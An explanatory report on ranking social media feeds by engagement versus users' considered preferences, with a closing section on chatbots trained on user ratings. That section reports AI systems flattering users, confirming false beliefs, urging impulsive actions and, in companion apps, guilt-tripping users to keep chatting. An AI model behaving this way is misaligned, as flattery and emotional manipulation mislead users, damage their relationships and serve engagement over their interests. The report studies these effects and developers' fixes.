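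Hiding a post takes deliberate effort, so the increase suggests that people liked the unranked feed less. The increase probably overstates how much worse the posts were, though, because people who scroll further have more posts to hide. If they saw 25% more posts, for instance, the chance of hiding any one of them would have risen by only 20%.

The unranked feed also showed twice as many posts from public pages that people didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on them. The researcher noted that Facebook normally demoted such posts heavily because users kept complaining about their quality. Some of the ranking's advantage therefore came from a rule based on complaints rather than from predicting engagement.

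People scrolled for longer in the 2018 trial but spent less time on the platforms in the 2020 trial. They may search harder at first and give up later, or the extra posts from unfamiliar pages may have made the 2018 feed slower to get through. The 2018 result also suggests that viewing time can be a misleading signal, since people spent longer on a feed they seem to have liked less.

### Re-ranking posts by their tone

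Researchers can change a feed without the platform's help by using a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment that did this on X with 1,256 participants during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to identify posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party.

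*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing people fewer hostile posts reduced the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and towards the other by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. It also reports that this gap did not change when Gauthier and others switched X users between the platform's ranked and chronological feeds. Targeting hostile posts may therefore narrow the gap more than removing the ranking altogether.

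Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people, randomly assigned to one of five new rankings or to a control group. All the feeds went through the researchers' server with the same delay, so a slower feed could not explain a difference between groups.

Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments. One promoted "bridging" qualities such as compassion, curiosity, respect and careful reasoning. The other promoted the same qualities and demoted insults, threats, moral outrage and similar features. The remaining three rankings brought in new posts. One replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, another replaced them with ones a language model predicted both parties would find valuable, and the third added news from 95 reliable outlets across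 the political spectrum.

The table compares each ranking with the control group. The first two columns are in standard deviations. The party gap combines the warmth scale with how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The experience index covers whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen content they thought bad for the world. A lower score is worse. The last three columns are in minutes a day. An asterisk marks statistically significant results at the 5% level.

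| Ranking | Party gap | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Promote bridging, demote toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Defy stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Valued by both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

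Across all five rankings, the party gap shrank by 0.027 SD. On the warmth scale alone, it shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, but that result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

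The most relevant result for emotion comes from the ranking that demoted outrage and insults, which reduced use by about 7% on Facebook and 12% on Reddit but increased it by about 16% on X. If such posts were what kept people on the platforms, use should have fallen on all three. However, participants used X for an average of only three minutes a day on the computers in the study, and use varied so much that a few heavy users could have affected the figure. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can't be assumed to have found the best available trade-off between engagement and social benefit.

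They report average changes in time spent of −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X across all five rankings. These averages may describe only the two reordering rankings, because they almost exactly match the combined results for those two, whereas a simple average of all five gives −0.29, −0.12 and +0.13.

Despite less hostility, the experience index fell by 0.038 SD overall, mainly because of the rankings that added news or posts defying stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have been upsetting, that posts contradicting people's beliefs can be unpleasant, or that the new posts displaced ones people valued. The ranking that demoted outrage had no significant effect on the index. The researchers also used in-feed surveys to ask people whether the platform was making them feel angry, sad or disgusted that day. They found no difference but got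 too few answers to rule one out.

The experiment has other limits. Nearly half of those who installed the extension removed it within a week, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey. The extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media, and creators had no reason to write differently for so few readers. Stray and colleagues therefore expect larger effects if a platform ranked everyone's feed this way. That is plausible for the party gap, but users' experiences might also worsen further.

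### Ranking by people's own values and choices

The researchers in those experiments decided which posts were good, but Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users decide in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. Users set priorities among 19 basic values, taken from the same theory that Epstein and colleagues used in their study of X's feed. A language model labels the values each post expresses, and the user's priorities determine how much each value counts in the ranking. For example, someone who turns caring up and dominance down would see a neighbour's fundraiser above a boast about humiliating a rival.

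In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, the researchers took the weights from a questionnaire or from controls that people adjusted while watching their feed change. They then showed each person the new feed beside X's feed, without labels, and asked which reflected their values. People could tell the two apart, but less easily when they had adjusted several values at once.

Ranking posts by values produced an order almost unrelated to X's. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average rank correlation with the original was 0.06, so any two posts kept their relative order about 53% of the time. A ranking based on values would therefore be a drastic change for most people. But the experiments tested whether people could recognise their feed, not whether they would enjoy it or keep using it.

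In the earlier experiment on actual and ideal preferences, people clicked more on recommendations based on their actual preferences, but were more willing to use the service again when recommendations were based on their ideal preferences. A platform that used clicks to choose between the two would therefore pick the wrong one, even for its own long-term interests.

Another approach is to leave the ranking alone and help people choose which sources it draws on. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025, *Frictions in News Consumption*) recruited more than 3,000 Facebook users and asked them how politically slanted and how reliable they would ideally like their news to be. The pages they followed were typically more extreme and less reliable than they wanted. Most said they had never deliberately chosen these pages from the full range, and had instead relied on suggestions from Facebook and friends.

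About a week later, some participants saw a list of popular news outlets and could follow or unfollow each one with a click. Among those who got the list with no other information, 73% followed or unfollowed at least one page. The average slant of the pages people followed, in either direction, fell by 0.24 SD across the groups that used the list. That is about half the difference between partisans and independents in the study.

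Reliability improved by 0.21 SD, but only when the list came with reliability ratings. People already had a fair idea of how slanted their pages were (their estimates correlated with the researchers' measure at 0.61) but little idea of how reliable they were (0.19). Ratings without the list had no detectable effect. People seem to have needed both the information and an easy way to act on it.

The changes lasted at least four weeks and brought the pages people followed closer to their stated ideals. Following a page more than doubled the chance of visiting that outlet's site over the next month. To check that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, the team gave up access to one group's Facebook data before the choice and asked for it back afterwards. The pages that group followed became more reliable too.

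However, the list itself influenced the result. It was politically balanced, and people rarely added pages that weren't on it. The outlets they chose from it brought them closer to their ideals, but if a platform offered a lopsided list, their choices might be lopsided too.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

All of these methods require either a judgement about which posts are good or some effort from users. Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to avoid this by using a rare signal that users already give, the "See less often" tap, which they took to mean the user did not value the item. They applied the method to three days of Twitter notifications that recommended tweets.

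For illustration, suppose Twitter sends a million notifications picked by its algorithm, and half of them have no value to the people who receive them.

1. The researchers first need to know how often people click on notifications they don't value. They look at notifications that Twitter sent at random, and assume that nobody valued those. Suppose people clicked on 4% of them.
2. If people click on unvalued notifications from the algorithm equally often, they click on 4% of 500,000, or 20,000.
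3. Suppose 400 of the notifications that people clicked on also got a "See less often" tap. All 400 must be unvalued, so people tap on 2% of the unvalued notifications they click.
4. Suppose that people who clicked and then replied tapped "See less often" only 0.1% of the time. If unvalued notifications get taps 2% of the time whether or not people reply, then 0.1/2, or 5%, of the notifications with replies were unvalued.

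The estimated chance that someone valued a notification she replied to is therefore 95%. The same calculation works for any other action or combination of actions:

$$P(\text{valued}\mid\text{actions})=1-\frac{\text{tap rate after those actions}}{\text{tap rate for unvalued items}}$$

The full method also accounts for the order in which people do things. In an early version that didn't, a click lowered the estimated chance that someone valued a notification, because people often look at something before rejecting it. With order included, the estimated chance was 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 93% after a reply and 95% after lingering for more than 12 seconds.

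We should be suspicious of the 93% figure for replies, given how poorly replies matched people's values on X. The method could overestimate it because angry people may reply instead of tapping "See less often". If people who reply to something they don't value tap only 0.2% of the time, instead of 2%, the same data would imply that half of the notifications with replies were unvalued, not 5%. Notifications may also attract fewer angry replies than a feed does, so the figure could be right for notifications but wrong elsewhere.

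A platform can rerun the method when people's habits change, without choosing new weights by hand. But the method depends on some strong assumptions, including that every random notification was worthless. Milli, Belli and Hardt call that step a rough estimate to use with care. They checked whether the estimates looked sensible, such as whether a retweet counted for more than a click, but did not compare them with users' survey answers, a comparison they list among the tests still to do.

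### Inferring value from return visits

*System-2 Recommenders*, the 2024 paper by Agarwal and others, uses the timing of people's visits instead. It assumes that everything a person sees affects how soon she comes back, in two ways. Immediate gratification makes her more likely to return for a short while, and lasting usefulness makes her slightly more likely to return for a long time. In simplified form, her rate of visits at any moment is

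$$\text{visit rate}=\text{base rate}+\sum_i\left(u_i\,e^{-t_i/L}+g_i\,e^{-t_i/S}\right)$$

*i* indexes the items she has seen, *t*ᵢ is the time since she saw item *i*, *u*ᵢ is the item's lasting effect and *g*ᵢ is its immediate effect. *L* is long and *S* is short, so the lasting effect fades more slowly than the immediate one.

Suppose a cookery video raises a user's visit rate by 0.2 visits a day, an effect that fades over about ten days, while a video of a shouting match raises it by one visit a day but fades over about half a day. The shouting match produces about three times as many extra visits in the first 12 hours (0.32 compared with 0.10), but the cookery video produces four times as many in total (2 compared with 0.5). A platform can estimate *u* and *g* from the timing of many visits, then rank by *u* alone.

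Agarwal and others proved that the two effects can be separated if people behave as the model assumes, and tested the method on simulated data. The effects are harder to separate in real behaviour because habits also last, as Allcott and colleagues found with phone use. If a compulsive app builds a habit that lasts for weeks, this method would count the extra visits as evidence that the app is useful.

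### What platforms do with surveys and quality signals

Platforms already use some signals other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) pools the knowledge of researchers and platform staff. They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, but concluded that platforms can retain even more users by adding surveys about individual posts and measures of quality. Quality measures tend to lower engagement at first, so a short trial can make a change look like a failure even if it would eventually retain more users.

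They also reported that few people use controls over their feeds, but that the choices made by people who use them agree well with surveys and measures of quality. Changes in ranking often affect what people report experiencing, such as harassment, but seldom measurably affect broader attitudes or well-being. The results from Stray and colleagues fit that pattern. Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own tests, which outsiders can't check.

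Surveys reach only a small share of users, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow explained in 2021 that the company asks some viewers to give videos they have watched one to five stars. He said YouTube counts viewing time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five, and predicts ratings for other viewers.

Facebook similarly trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world" and demoted them, according to the *New York Times* report *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*. This made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often, so the team tried a different approach. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion about retention therefore doesn't hold for every signal. Users may come back for posts even when they consider them bad for the world.

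Another signal is approval from people who usually disagree. X uses it to decide which Community Notes (corrections written by users) to display, and Meta has used it to rank comments, according to Stray and colleagues. This signal is harder for one angry faction to manipulate than a count of likes.

Some services let users choose how their feed works. Facebook now offers a chronological feed, and Bluesky, a smaller network, lets people subscribe to feeds others have designed. Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback* reports that regulators increasingly require chronological feeds, although most users dislike them. The trials suggest why users dislike them, but the option to switch is still useful to those who want it.

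### What the alternatives cost

The most obvious downside for a platform is lower use. Use fell substantially when Guess and colleagues removed the ranking, but the drop was small and inconsistent when Stray and colleagues changed it. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, found that after Facebook demoted engagement bait (posts written to solicit likes or comments), people logged off less often relative to Twitter. Lower use isn't always bad for users, since many set limits on their own phone use when researchers let them.

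Surveys also produce little data. Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million actions such as likes and shares, but their analysis of in-feed survey questions covers about 10,800 answers, or little more than one per participant. A platform with so few answers has to predict the rest from behaviour, which could bring back the problem surveys were meant to solve. To do this safely, it would have to check the predictions for people who rarely answer.

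Asking people what they want might also narrow what they see. The simulated feed in the Twitter audit, which ranked tweets by users' own answers, contained fewer tweets from the other political side. But the Facebook users who chose from a balanced list of news outlets became less partisan in what they followed. Someone may want a variety of sources in principle and still reject each opposing tweet, so whether a platform asks about sources or individual tweets could affect whether the feed becomes broader or narrower. A narrower feed may also do less harm to attitudes than critics expect, since cutting like-minded posts by a third did not change users' attitudes.

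Creators adapt to what a platform rewards, as publishers and political parties did after Facebook's 2018 change. After Facebook demoted engagement bait, recently established news sites lost visitors from Facebook relative to Twitter. Chiou and Tucker found some evidence that more internet-savvy sites recovered faster. Those sites may have improved their posts or just found another way around the rules.

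Creators can take similar shortcuts when a model scores a post's tone. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward nuance, but dropped that measure because it mostly responded to the length of a comment. If a platform had used it, people could have ranked higher by writing more. Survey answers are harder to fake because they come from readers, but once a platform predicts those answers from the text, creators can tailor their writing to get a better prediction.

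## Do chatbots trained on users' ratings show the same gap?

People tend to rate flattering chatbot replies highly, even if they come away less willing to apologise after a quarrel. This resembles the gap between engagement and considered preference on feeds, but here the signal is users' ratings, which are closer to stated preferences than clicks are. Developers train chatbots partly on these ratings.

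### How a chatbot learns from ratings

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge collection of writing to produce text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company then tunes the model behind ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate good answers from people or other models. It then writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

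To get one of these signals, developers can show people two replies and ask which is better. They then train a preference model to predict the choices by giving each reply a score, *r*. In a common version, the chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 55% of people prefer a flattering reply to a frank one, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher. Training then pushes the model towards flattery unless another signal outweighs it, so a slight preference among raters can become a consistent tendency in the chatbot.

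Training on ratings directly changes what a chatbot writes, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts, and creators take time to adapt to its ranking. Developers also usually tune one default version of a chatbot for everyone, while a feed ranks posts separately for each user. Pooling ratings favours tastes that most people share, probably including a liking for being told they were right.

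A thumbs-up also differs from a click because users have to form an opinion of a reply to rate it, which makes their ratings more like the answers in the Twitter audit. However, they usually rate the reply before they have acted on its advice. If such ratings mislead, asking people what they want won't be enough to close the gap, because when they are asked will also matter.

### An update that test users liked

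OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered users, and the company also described it as validating doubts, "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

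A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the frank reply scores higher. If the company adds the ratings with a weight of 0.75, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.275 to 1.175. The same is true for any weight above 0.5.

Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. Within two days of completing the release, the company could see the problem clearly from its monitoring, which included user feedback.

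Users' reactions therefore encouraged the release and then helped to expose the mistake. The first users may have tired of the flattery or differed from the wider public, and OpenAI's account doesn't show which. It also doesn't establish that the thumbs-up data caused the problem. OpenAI calls the data a likely contributor, but reports no test of the same update trained without it. In its first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said more bluntly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

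### Flattery and persuasion

A flattering reply endorses what the user did or thinks. It may also stir her feelings or change her mind, but it doesn't have to. She can enjoy a compliment without believing it, and a dry reply can convince her that she was right.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on flattery with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or criticise their actions. The table shows how much the flattering replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with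 the critical ones.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

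People rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, but were 10–28% less willing to repair the relationship after receiving them. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

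In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so making a chatbot sound colder would probably not remove this effect. The result doesn't rule out emotion as a reason for the high ratings, because people may still enjoy being told they were right.

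In the second experiment, people rated a reply higher when they thought a person had written it, but that belief made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A reply can therefore influence people just as much when they think less of it, so their ratings are a poor measure of its influence.

The researchers did not include a neutral reply in the comparison, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each quarrel, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiment shows that immediate approval is a poor guide to whether advice encourages people to make amends. That isn't quite the same as whether they value the advice on reflection, and the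 experiment doesn't show that people later thought less of the flattering advice.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in how people use Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that might weaken users' own judgement. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's belief that colleagues were spying on her, declare her partner a narcissist, or write every message she sent him.

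Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with at least a moderate risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true in every subject area, so the pattern doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more generously.

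These ratings don't show that people liked being harmed. A shy person may have good reason to be grateful for help with a difficult message, even if the chatbot wrote all of it. The flags are also approximate. The researchers report that over 95% of the language model's judgements were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe.

In 0.018% of the December conversations, or about 270, users appeared to have acted against their own values because of the chatbot. Some had sent its messages to partners or relatives and then expressed regret, writing things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the rated sample, such conversations received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify them. They also examined each conversation separately, so they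 would have missed anyone who regretted the advice later and never mentioned it.

Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Most of these users expressed no regret and kept affirming the belief, even after acting on it, for instance by ending a relationship. Ratings are least useful in such cases because the reply has changed the rater's opinion.

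None of this isolates emotion. The researchers classified what the chatbot wrote but did not measure how users felt, and the most common way it risked distorting people's beliefs was by agreeing too much. Like the experiments on quarrels, the study is mainly evidence about flattery and persuasion.

### Emotional appeals

The clearest evidence on emotion comes from companion apps, which are marketed as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. They used GPT-4o to play the user and collected 1,200 farewells. In 37% of them, the app tried to prolong the conversation, for instance by making the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?") or offering a selfie.

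The researchers then tested such tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though this may amount to only a few extra messages because people normally write little after saying goodbye. A statistical analysis linked the increase to anger and curiosity, not to enjoyment. In a further experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

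This closely resembles the criticism of feeds, because an emotional provocation got more engagement from people who then thought worse of the product. Someone who stays out of curiosity to see the selfie may be responding to a clickbait trick, while someone who stays out of anger to object is more like a person writing an angry reply on X. But the study measured engagement after the goodbye, and doesn't show that the apps were trained on ratings or that such training produced the tactics. Also, only 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye in the three sets that De Freitas and colleagues checked.

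Pleasant emotion can also make a chatbot appealing. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, expressed simulated feelings and claimed to have had their own experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to either personal and emotional subjects or British politics. Participants were asked to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

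People who used the warmer versions felt slightly better after each conversation than those who used the colder ones, by about 2.5 points on average. They also found the chatbot more engaging, but no more helpful. The improvement in mood shrank over the month, and arousal fell whichever version people used. After four weeks, people who had used the warmer versions scored no better or worse on measures of emotional and social health.

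In the first session, people who discussed emotional subjects liked the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, by 3.9 points out of 100. Over the whole month, however, they rated it 4.3 points less helpful, and they ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD. The initial appeal of emotional conversations was therefore greater than their lasting value, although the chatbot may simply have been better at explaining policy than at helping with personal problems.

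People in the trial preferred a moderately warm version to the warmest, so a company that trained on their ratings would have a reason to stop before the extreme. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model still scored below the level that people in the trial liked best. Training on immediate approval could explain this trend, but so could a deliberate decision to make chatbots friendlier.

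### Would later ratings be better?

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the lead had fallen to 4 points, because people tired of the warmer versions and grew to like the colder ones. A developer that relied on first impressions would have overestimated the advantage of warmth almost threefold. But the warmer versions were still ahead after a month, so using later ratings would not have changed the ranking.

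Attachment grew as this appeal faded. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Sadness increased over time whichever version people used, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones, though mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder about parting from it, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Chance fluctuations in people's answers could account for some of these cases, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer version, about one more person showed this pattern than if they had used a colder one.

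The trial compares early ratings with later ones, but each rating was for the conversation that had just ended. To test delayed judgement directly, researchers would have to ask people about the same reply twice, once when they received it and again after they had acted on it. Waiting should help when a message that seemed clever at first causes an argument the next day. It would help less when someone still believes a false story that the chatbot confirmed, so researchers would also need to check whether the advice was accurate.

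Companies can train chatbots on more than users' approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger sets. Choosing from larger sets barely changed the share of selected replies that took over the user's judgement. Users' thumbs-up ratings had suggested a clear bias towards such replies. The preference model didn't show that bias, but it didn't make such replies much less common either.

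After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it was changing how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised to test for flattery before each release and to block releases over behaviour problems even when users' responses looked good. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers now often also train models on examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central part.
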